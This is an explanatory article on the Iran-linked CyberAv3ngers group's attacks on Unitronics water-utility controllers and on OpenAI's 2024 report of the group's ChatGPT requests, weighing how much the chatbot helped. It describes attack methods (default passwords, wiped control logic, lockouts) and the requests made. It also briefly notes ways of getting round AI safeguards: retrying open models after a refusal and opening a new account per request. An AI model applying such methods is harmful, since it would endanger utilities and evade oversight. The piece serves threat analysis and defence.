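# CyberAv3ngers' use of ChatGPT to research industrial control systems, disclosed in 2024

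## Who are CyberAv3ngers, and how did they attack water utilities?

CyberAv3ngers is a hacking group that breaks into the equipment that runs water systems and other infrastructure. The United States and several allied governments link it to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the armed force that guards the country's revolutionary government. The group drew wide attention in late 2023, when it took over Israeli-made controllers at American and Irish water utilities and put anti-Israel messages on their screens. In October 2024 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts that appeared to belong to the group and had asked about industrial equipment. How much a chatbot could have helped depends on what the group could already do without one, which the 2023 attacks help show.

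### Controllers, screens and factory passwords

Water utilities have to keep tanks filled and pipes under pressure around the clock, often from small, unstaffed stations. They automate this work with industrial control systems (ICS), the computers and devices that run physical processes such as pumping water or distributing power. ICS are one kind of operational technology (OT), which includes all hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, unlike the office IT used for email and billing.

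The key device at a pumping station is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a stored program, and switches pumps, valves or motors on or off. A simple program might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below one mark and stop it at a higher one. Engineers often write the station's program, or control logic, in "ladder logic", a notation that looks like the rungs of a ladder, with each rung linking conditions to an action. Operators see and change what the controller is doing on a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). The Vision series made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, combines the controller and screen in one unit, so an intruder who gains access to the controller also gains access to the screen.

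Many utilities connect their controllers to the internet so that an employee or an outside contractor can check on a remote station without driving there. This is safe enough behind a firewall and a good password, but risky when a device sits directly on the public internet with its default username and password, which manufacturers usually print in public manuals. Vision controllers accept remote connections on a standard network port, 20256. Anyone can scan the internet for devices that respond on that port, try the default password on each, and log in to those whose owners never changed it. Some owners had set no password at all. The intruder logs in the same way a maintenance engineer would, so the attack doesn't require malicious software or a newly discovered flaw.

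Devices in this state were common more because of money than technology. Levy (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *If you told me to list 10 things that would go wrong*, that the United States has more than 50,000 water utilities, most of them small local bodies with few or no cybersecurity staff. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed that states audit the cybersecurity of water systems. Three states sued, and the agency withdrew the rule that October, a month before the attacks on American utilities began. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, later said such audits could have found the weaknesses the attackers used.

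### The Unitronics campaign

In October 2023, CyberAv3ngers claimed on its Telegram channel to have attacked programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in Israel. From November 22, intruders using the group's name got into several American water facilities. The fullest account of both is the FBI's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), advisory AA23-335A, issued with other US agencies and Israel's National Cyber Directorate and updated in December 2024. In both countries, the devices were reachable from the internet and had a default password or none.

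The best-known victim was the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, which supplies about 22,000 people outside Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. On November 25, 2023, the attackers disabled the Unitronics controller at a booster station that regulates water pressure for two townships, according to WaterWorld's *Aliquippa, Pennsylvania suffers cyberattack on booster station PLC*. The authority's general manager, Robert Bible, told reporters that the device automatically controls the water levels in the authority's tanks, according to TribLive. The attackers left a message on the screen that read "You have been hacked, down with Israel" and called any equipment "made in Israel" a "legal target" for the group.

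An alarm went off at once. Crews took the system offline and ran the station by hand, and no customer lost water. The attackers never reached the treatment plant. Levy found that the authority had never had outside help with cybersecurity, either for its 1930s plant or for the $18.5 million one it was building. Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told Levy the same was true of "tens of thousands of utilities across the country".

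Five days later the same message appeared on a screen in a pumphouse in County Mayo, on Ireland's west coast, and this time the water stopped. The pumphouse served a private group scheme, a small supply run by its residents. In *Anti-Israeli hackers leave 180 Mayo homes without water in cyberattack*, Noel Walsh, a member of the scheme, told Quinn that the committee normally got phone alerts when something went wrong, but none came. The caretaker found the message when he went down to look. Bypassing the controller so that water could flow manually took all of Friday, and supply returned that night. (Quinn's article gave the controller's make as "Eurotronics", almost certainly a slip for Unitronics.) *Irish Utility Experiences Water Disruption* (2023), a December 7 notice from WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing center, placed the outage in the previous week, so the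 two days without water were November 30 and December 1. Quinn reported that 180 homes were affected, while the Irish government put the number at about 160 households in a statement to The Record for *Two-day water outage in remote Irish region caused by pro-Iran hackers*.

The intruders probably treated Mayo no more harshly than Aliquippa, but the Irish scheme lacked Aliquippa's working alarm and crews who could switch to manual operation quickly. The group seems to have targeted a brand of device rather than particular utilities. The Irish government said the attackers had exploited the controllers worldwide and had not singled out Ireland, and researchers at the security firm Secureworks, in Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*, called the campaign "global and likely opportunistic".

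According to the FBI's later count, the group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States between November 2023 and January 2024, probably in four waves. At least 34 of them were in water and wastewater systems. The U.S. total would not include the Irish controller.

### More than a message on a screen

For about a year the public picture was one of vandalized displays. When the US government responded with sanctions in February 2024, the State Department described intruders who had used default credentials to display an anti-Israel message, in a statement preserved as Iran Watch's *Designating Iranian Cyber Officials* (2024). The update to AA23-335A of December 18, 2024 changed this picture a good deal. It contains a list of what the intruders did once they had logged in:

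| What the intruders did | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Erased the control logic and loaded their own file, with no inputs or outputs | The controller no longer did its job |
| Renamed the device | Operators could not connect remotely, since the connection requires the name |
| Set the software version of their file to an older one | The operators' engineering workstation could no longer communicate with the controller |
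| Disabled upload and download, and set a password on uploads | Operators could not remove the message or reprogram the device remotely |
| Moved remote communication from port 20256 to 20257 | Connections to the usual port failed |
| Left their own file unsaved in the device's permanent memory | Nobody could retrieve it afterwards |
| Put their message on the screen | Operators could not see the normal readings |

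The change in the first row affects the water supply most. A program with no inputs or outputs can't read sensors or switch pumps, so the station stops regulating itself, whatever the screen shows. Most of the other changes slowed recovery. An engineer who tried to fix the controller remotely would find the wrong name, port and software version, and would have to match the version or drive out and reset the device to its factory state. Changes like these would explain why the Mayo scheme spent a whole day bypassing one controller.

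The intruders also prepared custom logic files for each type of device they hit, including older models, and left the message as text on at least one unit that could not show images. So somebody in the group had spent time learning the Unitronics product range. But an empty program is about the simplest control logic to write, and it requires no knowledge of what the pump is for or what pressure would burst a pipe. The FBI and its partners warned that this level of access could allow "more profound" physical effects, but the 2023 actions they listed all either disabled the controller's function or made it harder to restore.

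### The people behind the name

CyberAv3ngers presents itself as an activist group. It posts on Telegram and X, and it has stamped its images with a logo in the colors of the Palestinian flag. Western governments regard it as a public name used by a state's operators. On December 1, 2023, less than a week after Aliquippa, CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, joined the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Environmental Protection Agency and Israel's cyber directorate in attributing the attacks to "IRGC-affiliated" actors. Canadian and British agencies signed the 2024 update. US agencies now tie the group to the IRGC's Cyber Electronic Command, the corps' hacking arm. In CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), French agencies named a unit within that command, Shahid Kaveh, and described CyberAv3ngers as one of several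 activist "avatars" used to publicly claim some of the unit's attacks.

If the French account is right, CyberAv3ngers is the name of a mouthpiece, and the people who post under it may not be the people who log in to the controllers. That would also help explain why there are so many aliases. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists Hydro Kitten, Storm-0784, APT Iran, Bauxite, Mr. Soul, Soldiers of Solomon, UNC5691 and Shahid Kaveh Group as names for the same actors. Some are other personas, and others are security companies' labels for activity they track.

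Seven agencies from four countries signed the 2024 update, which gives it substantial backing, but they have published far more about the intruders' techniques than about how they traced the intruders to the IRGC. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalog of hacking groups, still calls the affiliation "suspected". Iran has never acknowledged that Shahid Kaveh exists. In November 2026, its foreign ministry called a French accusation against the IRGC over attacks on supermarket refrigerators "baseless and biased", according to *What is Shahid Kaveh, the Iran cyberunit tied to France's fridge hacking?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

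The group's claims are weak evidence, because it has a record of claiming attacks that did not happen. In 2020 hackers calling themselves Cyber Avengers took credit for a power cut in Israel that an executive at the electricity company attributed to a technical fault. In July 2023 screenshots supposedly taken from the control systems of BAZAN, an Israeli oil refiner, appeared under that name. The company dismissed them as "entirely fabricated", according to Hackread's *Israeli Oil Refinery Giant BAZAN Hit by Fresh Wave of Cyber Attacks*, although its website was unreachable from Britain at the time.

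The clearest example of CyberAv3ngers presenting old material as a new hack is its claim about the Dorad power station. On October 8, 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, the group announced that it had hacked the plant and posted pictures as proof. In Securelist's *A hack in hand is worth two in the bush*, the security company Kaspersky traced the pictures to an archive that a different group, Moses Staff, had leaked in June 2022. CyberAv3ngers had cropped them and added its logo. It also claimed to have knocked Dorad's website offline, apparently to make the larger story more believable. Kaspersky saw little evidence that the Cyber Avengers of 2020 and the Telegram channel opened in September 2023 were run by the same people, but US agencies treat them as one persona dating back to 2020.

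### Sanctions and a reward

On February 2, 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Cyber Electronic Command under a counterterrorism order, which froze any property they held in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them. Its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*, names Hamid Reza Lashgarian as the command's head and lists the other five as Mahdi Lashgarian, Hamid Homayunfal, Milad Mansuri, Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar and Reza Mohammad Amin Saberian. The Treasury also said that the Unitronics operation "did not disrupt any critical services". This is true for Aliquippa's customers but hard to reconcile with the two days without water in Mayo, unless the department meant only American services.

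On August 7, 2024, the State Department's Rewards for Justice program offered up to $10 million for information on the same six men, The Record's *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian leaders behind CyberAv3ngers* reported. The offer included possible relocation for informants, according to VOA's *Reward Money for Information on Iranian Government Hackers*, an editorial stating the US government's position. In a later reward notice, which The Record covered, the department said another official, Amir Yaryab, oversees the group's operations.

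### How skilled was the group?

WaterISAC's advisory *CISA and Partners Confirm Additional Activity into Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs* (December 2, 2023) described the attackers as "low-skilled actors using unsophisticated tactics" who so far posed a low-impact risk. Its reasons were that exposed controllers are "exceedingly trivial to discover" and that the default passwords are well known to attackers.

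WaterISAC's judgment of how the group got in has held up well, but it needs some adjusting for what the group did next, because it was published a year before the FBI and its partners described the replaced control logic and the lockouts. Those required familiarity with one manufacturer's products and some thought about how a utility would try to recover, but no understanding of the water system being controlled. By November 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks were describing a group that had moved on to manipulating safety controls, which it had not done in the 2023 campaign (Unit 42, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, 2026).

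Before any known use of ChatGPT, the group could already find exposed Unitronics devices, log in with a published password, and stop them from working in a way that took hours to undo. General information about default passwords from a chatbot would have added very little to what the group knew, but help with other manufacturers' equipment, or with the networks behind a controller, would have been more useful.

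## What did the group ask ChatGPT, and what did OpenAI do?

The requests that OpenAI made public in October 2024 include questions about other manufacturers' equipment and about the ordinary computer networks around a controller. They appear in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), a collection of eleven case studies, three about hacking and eight about online deception, mostly with fake social media accounts. The CyberAv3ngers case fills about two pages.

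OpenAI announced the whole report on October 9, 2024, in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), with the words "Today, we are publishing". SC Media's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT use by CyberAv3ngers, Android malware developers* also gave the day as a Wednesday, which October 9 was. The later web version of the case study, OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), is dated October 1, probably as a stand-in for the month.

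### The 17 requests

OpenAI put 17 requests in a table and gave each one a label. Grouped by label, with the wording shortened, they are:

| OpenAI's label | What the accounts asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance (6) | Industrial routers commonly used in Jordan; electricity companies, contractors and common PLCs in Jordan; industrial protocols and ports that can connect to the internet; the default password for a Tridium Niagara device; the default login for a Hirschmann industrial router; known flaws in CrushFTP, Cisco's Integrated Management Controller and Asterisk |
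| Scripting (2) | Why a piece of bash code returned an error; a Modbus TCP/IP client |
| Vulnerability research (3) | Scanning a network for exploitable flaws; scanning zip files for them; example code for "process hollowing" |
| Detection evasion (2) | How to obfuscate a script in Excel; obfuscating code that the user supplied |
| Post-compromise activity (4) | How to copy a SAM file; an alternative to the program mimikatz; how to export a password with the program pwdump; how to access user passwords in macOS |

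The table probably lists only some of the requests. OpenAI wrote that the accounts asked for default logins for "various PLCs" and that some requests pointed to Central Europe. But the only default logins requested in the table are for a building-automation device and a router, and no row mentions a Central European country.

**Reconnaissance.** In two of these requests, the group started with a country. Someone who knows which routers and PLCs are common in Jordan knows which manuals to read and which devices to search for. Contractors' names are useful too, since contractors often have remote access to the sites they maintain. In 2023, the group seems to have chosen targets differently, going after one Israeli brand wherever it could find it. OpenAI wrote only that the details "suggested an interest in, or targeting of" Jordan and Central Europe. It listed the group's usual targets as Israel,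 the United States and Ireland.

The group also asked a more general question about protocols and ports. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages between devices, and a port is a numbered channel on which a device listens for them. Many industrial protocols have a usual port, so a list of these ports helps an attacker search for exposed devices, just as knowing port 20256 helped with finding Unitronics controllers.

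None of the 17 requests mentions Unitronics. Tridium, a Honeywell company, makes the Niagara platform, which connects heating, lighting, energy and security systems, according to BeyondMachines' *Multiple vulnerabilities reported in Tridium Niagara Framework*. Hirschmann is a brand of industrial networking equipment. Its routers connect the machines at a site to other networks, so an intruder who logs in to one may be able to reach controllers that are not visible from the internet. The last request in this group has little to do with industry. It concerns CrushFTP, which transfers files; Cisco's controller, which lets administrators manage servers remotely; and Asterisk, which runs office phone systems.

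**Scripting.** Scripts are short programs that automate a task, often written in bash or Python. According to OpenAI, some of the scripts used public security-testing tools to find vulnerable systems automatically. The request for a Modbus client came closest to operating a controller. Modbus is a decades-old protocol supported by controllers from many manufacturers, and a client is the program that sends them requests. It can read a value such as a tank level and change it if the controller allows it. Engineers routinely write such clients and free ones are easy to find, so the request doesn't indicate much skill, but it suggests the group was interested in more than one brand of equipment.

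Scanning a network means checking many devices for known weaknesses, which defenders also do. In process hollowing, by contrast, an attacker starts a legitimate program and replaces its contents in memory so that malicious code runs under a trusted name.

To evade detection, attackers can obfuscate code, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is harder for people or antivirus software to recognize. Excel files can contain small programs, which attackers have long used to get malicious code onto office computers.

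All four post-compromise requests are about collecting passwords from a computer the intruder can already use. Windows keeps scrambled versions of its local users' passwords in the SAM file. Mimikatz and pwdump are well-known tools for extracting passwords or their scrambled forms. Security software scans for mimikatz in particular, which may be why someone wanted an alternative.

Only six of the 17 requests are plainly about industrial equipment or the companies that use it. The other eleven would help someone break into almost any organization. In 2023 the attackers could reach the controllers directly from the internet, so they didn't need to go through office computers. Better-protected utilities keep their controllers behind other networks, so an intruder might have to start from an office computer, steal passwords and work inward. The people behind the accounts may have been preparing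 for such targets. They may also have been doing ordinary espionage, particularly if, as the US government believes, CyberAv3ngers is a persona used by the IRGC's cyber command.

### Where the labels came from

OpenAI took most of its labels from Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, published on February 14, 2024 as part of joint research by the two companies. Microsoft defined nine categories of misuse of large language models (LLMs) and proposed adding them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attack techniques. OpenAI headed its column "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which makes the scheme sound more settled than it was.

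Some of the labels fit badly. "Post-compromise activity" isn't one of Microsoft's nine categories. The closest label is "refined operational command techniques", which Microsoft used when discussing two Chinese groups but left out of its list of definitions. Process hollowing doesn't fit well under "vulnerability research", which Microsoft defined as using a model to understand and identify potential weaknesses in software. It fits better under detection evasion, which covers methods that help malicious activity blend in.

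Conversely, OpenAI classified the request about flaws in CrushFTP and the other products as reconnaissance, although Microsoft had classified a North Korean group's questions about publicly known flaws as vulnerability research. The category totals are therefore only a rough guide to what the accounts were doing, and the individual requests are more informative.

### A tip, then a ban

OpenAI said it detected the case "based on a tipoff" and that, according to "an assessment from a credible source", which it did not name, the accounts "appear to belong" to CyberAv3ngers. It relied on public reporting for the group's connection to the IRGC, which the government advisories support. The advisories do not support the link between the accounts and the group, for which outsiders have only the word of OpenAI and its source.

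The report's other two hacking cases, involving the groups SweetSpecter and STORM-0817, also began with tips. But OpenAI's own investigators found several of the influence and spam campaigns.

This difference is not surprising, given what the accounts asked. Technicians who have lost a manual also ask for a router's default password, and security students often ask about mimikatz. Such requests look suspicious mainly when one knows who is making them, and the companies and agencies that track a group's servers and email addresses are more likely to know that than an AI company is. In the SweetSpecter case, OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts by examining the infrastructure behind a series of phishing emails. Microsoft described a similar arrangement, in which its analysts study the infrastructure of known groups and pass their findings to OpenAI. Something like this may have exposed the CyberAv3ngers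 accounts, but OpenAI hasn't explained how they were linked to the group.

Relying on tips also means that nobody knows what the tips missed. The group may have had other accounts that the source never saw.

OpenAI banned the accounts. It said it had shared technical indicators with industry partners in the STORM-0817 case, but it did not say this about CyberAv3ngers. It also did not say whether anyone had warned electricity companies in Jordan.

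### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were involved, when the requests were made, which models were used or whether ChatGPT answered. It listed the requests under the heading "Completions", the usual term for a model's output, but summarized only what the users had asked.

ChatGPT presumably answered some of the group's questions, since OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group "limited, incremental capabilities". OpenAI did not say which ones, though a default password from a public manual matters much less than a working piece of disguised code. Microsoft gave more detail in February about a Chinese group it calls Salmon Typhoon, reporting that the model had declined to help develop code with potential malicious intent.

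The requests are undated, so they could have come before, during or after the Unitronics campaign. OpenAI mentioned the attacks in Aliquippa and Mayo as background about the group, but did not connect any of the 17 requests to those attacks or to any other.

Much of the press coverage was less careful. The headline of SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Iranian Hackers Used ChatGPT to Plan ICS Attacks* attributed a claim to OpenAI that it had not made, and the article changed "vulnerability research" to "vulnerability exploitation". Paganini (2024), *Iran and China-linked actors used ChatGPT for preparing attacks*, had a similar headline but a mostly accurate summary. The headlines have some basis, since looking up a country's electricity companies and the controllers they use could well be a step in planning an attack. But a reader would reasonably assume that there was a particular attack, and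 OpenAI had identified none.

Other outlets went further. The Cyber Express wrote that the group was using AI models to "fuel a fresh wave of cyberattacks", though OpenAI reported no such wave. The site also wrote that reconnaissance had "quickly escalated" into something worse, but OpenAI gave neither dates nor an order for the requests, so nobody outside the company could have seen an escalation. None of the 17 requests mentions an American water facility, but teiss' *OpenAI thwarts malicious campaigns amid global AI concerns* said the group was using ChatGPT to "refine attacks on U.S. water facilities".

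Tom's Hardware's *Chinese and Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and LLM tools to create malware* reported "over 20 cyberattacks created with ChatGPT", but OpenAI had counted more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks", including influence campaigns. SC Media was closer to OpenAI's findings, writing in its subheading on the case that the group had used ChatGPT to "research default credentials for ICS devices". Several outlets with stronger headlines did report, further down, OpenAI's view that the help had been limited.

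### What a ban can do

A ban cuts off the accounts a company has found. How much this hurts the users depends on what they were doing with the accounts and how easily they can replace them.

The best evidence in the same report comes from an influence operation that OpenAI called A2Z, which posted political comments in many languages and often praised the government of Azerbaijan. OpenAI identified around 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook. It cut off A2Z's access to its models in early June 2024, and those accounts went quiet through the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Some of them started posting again in late August. A small number of the new posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models, so the operators had probably found another supplier.

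The ban kept A2Z quiet for between two and three months, which is a good result when elections are the concern. But A2Z was unusually easy to disrupt. It used AI to write biographies for its fake accounts, analyze other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies, so losing the model disrupted several parts of its work at once. As far as the published requests show, CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT mostly to look things up and fix code, and its members could go back to a search engine the same day.

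Banned users can also open new accounts. After OpenAI banned a network that was producing political comments before Rwanda's elections, it found new accounts generating similar content and banned those too.

By late 2026, attackers had better alternatives. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported on a November 24 post by three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that paired automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so its developer has no account to close. Resellers sell access to a company's models, so customers can use them without signing up under their own names. The company can close a reseller's accounts if it finds them, but it may not know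 who the customers were.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's as "easy to overcome". He said that if a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again.

The NCSC officials were writing about attackers in general, so their remarks are not evidence that CyberAv3ngers took either route. However, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials identified Artex as the automated hacking software attracting the most attention at the time, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. A ban by one company would therefore probably hinder a group like CyberAv3ngers less in 2026 than it did in 2024.

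The investigation that led to the ban may have been more useful than the ban. OpenAI could use the requests to identify products that earlier public reporting on the group had not covered. Publishing the list gave owners of Niagara devices, Hirschmann routers and CrushFTP servers a reason to check their passwords and install updates. Such warnings are possible only while attackers use a service whose operator can read their requests, and OpenAI could not read them if the group moved to an open model on its own computers.

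## How much did ChatGPT help the group?

OpenAI said ChatGPT had hardly helped the group. To judge that claim, we have to compare what the group could do with ChatGPT to what it could have done without it, a difference researchers call "uplift". Without ChatGPT, the group would still have had search engines, product manuals, free hacking software and its members' own knowledge. A reply that gives an expert nothing new can therefore still help a beginner a good deal.

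Uplift can mean that attackers do something they could not otherwise have done, save time on work they already knew how to do, or attack more targets or more kinds of equipment with the same people. These overlap, since a group that saves enough time can spend it on more targets. But a model can save a lot of time without giving anyone a new ability, so ruling out new abilities doesn't settle how much the model helped.

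### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI wrote that it believed the interactions had not given CyberAv3ngers "any novel capability, resource, or information". It said its models had offered only "limited, incremental capabilities that are already achievable with publicly available, non-AI powered tools". It did not estimate how much time the group had saved or how many more targets the group could reach.

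In the summary of the full report, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that any of the operations it had disrupted had made "meaningful breakthroughs" in their ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences. It said this was consistent with its assessment of GPT-4o, released that May, in which it had not seen the model "materially advancing real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities". OpenAI made that assessment under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need.

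The GPT-4o assessment only weakly supports the conclusion about CyberAv3ngers. It concerned exploiting flaws in software, whereas the group got into the Unitronics controllers by logging in. A model could be poor at exploiting flaws and still be good at explaining a protocol or repairing a script. OpenAI also never said the accounts used GPT-4o.

OpenAI's wording also predates GPT-4o. In February 2024, OpenAI wrote that tests with outside security experts had found "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking in GPT-4, the previous model. It introduced its conclusion about CyberAv3ngers with the words "In line with our findings from other investigations". The conclusion looks more like OpenAI's existing view of its models, which this case didn't contradict, than a finding drawn from the group's conversations.

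### A password and a script

Nobody has measured how much the group gained from ChatGPT, so any estimate has to come from reasoning about the tasks. Among the published requests on industrial systems, ChatGPT probably helped least with the one for a router's default login and most with the one for a Modbus client.

Without ChatGPT, someone looking for the login would type the router's name and "default password" into a search engine, open the manual and find the right page. With ChatGPT, they can ask one question, in Persian if they like. This saves perhaps five minutes, or less if they check the answer, which would be sensible because chatbots sometimes make up such details. Repeating this for 50 products would save about four hours, which a group working for a state can easily spare.

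ChatGPT's contribution to the Modbus client is harder to judge. A programmer who knows the protocol could probably write a simple client in an hour with a free software library, so ChatGPT would again save them little time. Someone who codes poorly might connect to a controller and get back numbers that make no sense, perhaps because the manual counts memory addresses from one and the protocol counts them from zero. A beginner could lose days to mistakes like this, or give up. ChatGPT can produce a first version in a minute or so, and the user can then paste in each error message and ask for a correction. For someone who would otherwise have given up, this means being able to build a client they couldn't have built alone.

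A beginner who only wants to read or change one value doesn't need ChatGPT to write code, because a free ready-made client can do it. A custom script is more useful for repeating the same step on hundreds of devices. The client also shows only numbered values. Whether number 12 is a tank level or a pump speed depends on how an engineer set up that station, so ChatGPT can't identify the value unless someone supplies that information.

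It is unclear how well the people using the accounts could code. The 2023 attacks took some technical skill, but one of the users could not work out why a bash snippet was failing. A reasonable guess is that ChatGPT saved the group minutes on each password and between an hour and a few days on each script.

### The case for OpenAI's view, and the objections

OpenAI wrote that much of the group's activity was reconnaissance, seeking information that an attacker "would have historically retrieved via a search engine". Most of the published requests fit that description. A search engine could plausibly have provided default logins, recently disclosed flaws and lists of Jordanian electricity companies, and instructions for mimikatz and pwdump are also easy to find. The group's 2023 attacks had succeeded with default passwords.

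That earlier success is limited evidence, though, because it shows only that the group didn't need help with Unitronics controllers, and the requests were about other products. The remark about search engines also doesn't cover the accounts' debugging, which OpenAI mentioned separately. A search engine can find similar errors that other people have had, but a chatbot can also point to the mistake in code the user has just written.

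OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, since it sells ChatGPT and would rather find that it was of little use to Iranian hackers. But OpenAI chose to publish the case, and it included enough of the requests for outsiders to form their own view. For example, anyone can check whether a router's default password is easy to find. The conflict matters more for what outsiders can't check, such as ChatGPT's answers.

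OpenAI's report also doesn't show how heavily the group used ChatGPT. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the scale and frequency of attackers' use of OpenAI's tools were "not fully apparent" from the report. The report's table could describe one operator who asked 17 questions in an afternoon or a team that asked thousands over several months. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the conversations, which might contain working malicious code or show how its source identified the accounts. But publishing basic figures, such as the number of requests, would probably have carried neither risk.

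Another difficulty is that OpenAI can see a user ask for a script on its own platform, but not what happens when the user runs it elsewhere. Attackers may also use several companies' models, in which case investigators get "just a glimpse" of what they are doing, according to Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

OpenAI has been more careful about this in later reports. It wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) that judging the impact of an apparent Chinese surveillance project "would require inputs from multiple stakeholders". In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), it wrote that it could not independently verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer had done off its platform. It gave no such warning about the CyberAv3ngers case, which needed one just as much. However, the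 group may as easily have failed as succeeded where OpenAI couldn't see, and the scripts may never have worked.

The strongest objection seems to be that help can matter even when it isn't new. Zuls (2024) argued in *AI in APT Attacks*, an article on a University of Hawaii–West Oahu website, that AI lets state-backed groups learn faster and finish tedious tasks faster, such as finding default PLC passwords. Zuls compared ChatGPT to a free personal tutor.

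The point about learning is the stronger of the two, because a lack of passwords wasn't holding the group back, and help with learning is most useful to people moving on to unfamiliar equipment. OpenAI's word "incremental" is consistent with this kind of help but doesn't indicate how much there was.

### How OpenAI judged other groups

OpenAI and Microsoft had already studied another IRGC-linked group, which Microsoft calls Crimson Sandstorm, in joint work in February 2024. The group had used OpenAI's models to write phishing emails (including one posing as an international development agency), get code for collecting data from websites, and look for ways to switch off antivirus software. Here too, Microsoft reported that neither company had yet seen particularly novel attack techniques resulting from the use of AI, although help with writing convincing English is a more obvious gain for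 a Persian-speaking group than help with looking up a password.

STORM-0817, another Iran-based group in the October 2024 report, is a closer comparison. It was still developing malware that could copy contacts, call logs, screenshots and location data from Android phones. It asked ChatGPT to debug the malware and to help build the server that would communicate with infected phones. It was also building a tool to collect data from Instagram profiles, which it appeared to test on an Iranian journalist critical of the government, among others.

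OpenAI called STORM-0817's malware "relatively rudimentary". But a group can't look up what is wrong with its own unfinished program in a manual, so ChatGPT probably saved STORM-0817 more work than it saved CyberAv3ngers. OpenAI nevertheless described the help in almost the same words, except that it said STORM-0817 got limited, incremental capabilities "beyond" what non-AI tools offer, while CyberAv3ngers got capabilities that such tools already provide. This difference in wording is weak evidence that one group gained more than the other, since OpenAI also wrote that the STORM-0817 result was similar to what it had found with SweetSpecter, for which it had used a third wording.

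OpenAI continued to publish hacking cases in 2025, including several in the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its conclusions changed less than the activity did:

| Report | Users | What they wanted | OpenAI's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | SweetSpecter, suspected to be based in China | Information on software flaws, help with scripts, variations of a fake recruitment message | Apparently no novel capabilities beyond what public resources offered |
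| October 2024 | STORM-0817, based in Iran | Debugging of Android malware and its server | Limited, incremental capabilities beyond non-AI tools |
| February 2025 | Accounts potentially linked to North Korean groups | Tools for guessing remote-access passwords, phishing messages | No novel capability, or a refusal |
| June 2025 | "ScopeCreep", a Russian-speaking developer | Step-by-step improvements to Windows malware | An attempt to speed up development; capabilities "not particularly novel" |
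| June 2025 | Accounts linked to two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda | Password-guessing and port-scanning scripts, research on automating break-in tests with AI | No evidence of novel capabilities |
| October 2025 | Chinese-speaking operators targeting Taiwan's chip industry and others | Phishing emails in several languages, parts of malware | No novel offensive capabilities; "incremental efficiency" |

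The phrase "no novel capability" can cover uses ranging from simple questions to the repeated development of working malware, so it doesn't distinguish very well between them. A company can still use the phrase when an attacker has received a lot of help.

ScopeCreep shows how incremental help from ChatGPT can contribute to a complete attack. The developer opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, asked for one improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. The resulting program could steal passwords stored in web browsers and tried to hide from antivirus software. The developer spread it through a fake copy of a tool for video games. OpenAI noticed the activity early, and the company hosting the fake tool took it down. OpenAI saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

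### Has the wording changed?

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) examined how government-backed groups had used the company's chatbot, Gemini. Iranian groups were the heaviest users. TechTarget reported that Google had found groups from more than 20 countries misusing Gemini during 2024, but that the groups had not found novel techniques or vulnerabilities. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, later summarized the use up to that point as mostly "productivity gains".

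Google, a competitor with different data, reached a result similar to OpenAI's view of CyberAv3ngers, which is useful evidence. But it isn't fully independent confirmation, because Google was also judging a chatbot it sells, and its users were different people with different requests.

In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that within the previous year attackers had gone from using AI "just for productivity gains" to also deploying malware that used AI to change its behavior while running. In a later report on the end of 2025, Google called language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups' technical research, targeting and phishing, and included Iran among its examples. Language models could be essential to these groups' routine work without giving them new abilities, as search engines are for most office workers, but "essential" still suggests more help than "limited, incremental"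 does.

OpenAI still denied in October 2025 that its models gave attackers novel capabilities, but it had begun to describe the benefit more specifically. It wrote that the Chinese-speaking operators in that month's report had mainly valued speed and the ability to tailor messages to local readers. CyberScoop read the report as showing government agencies and criminals using AI to improve "the efficiency or scale" of their hacking.

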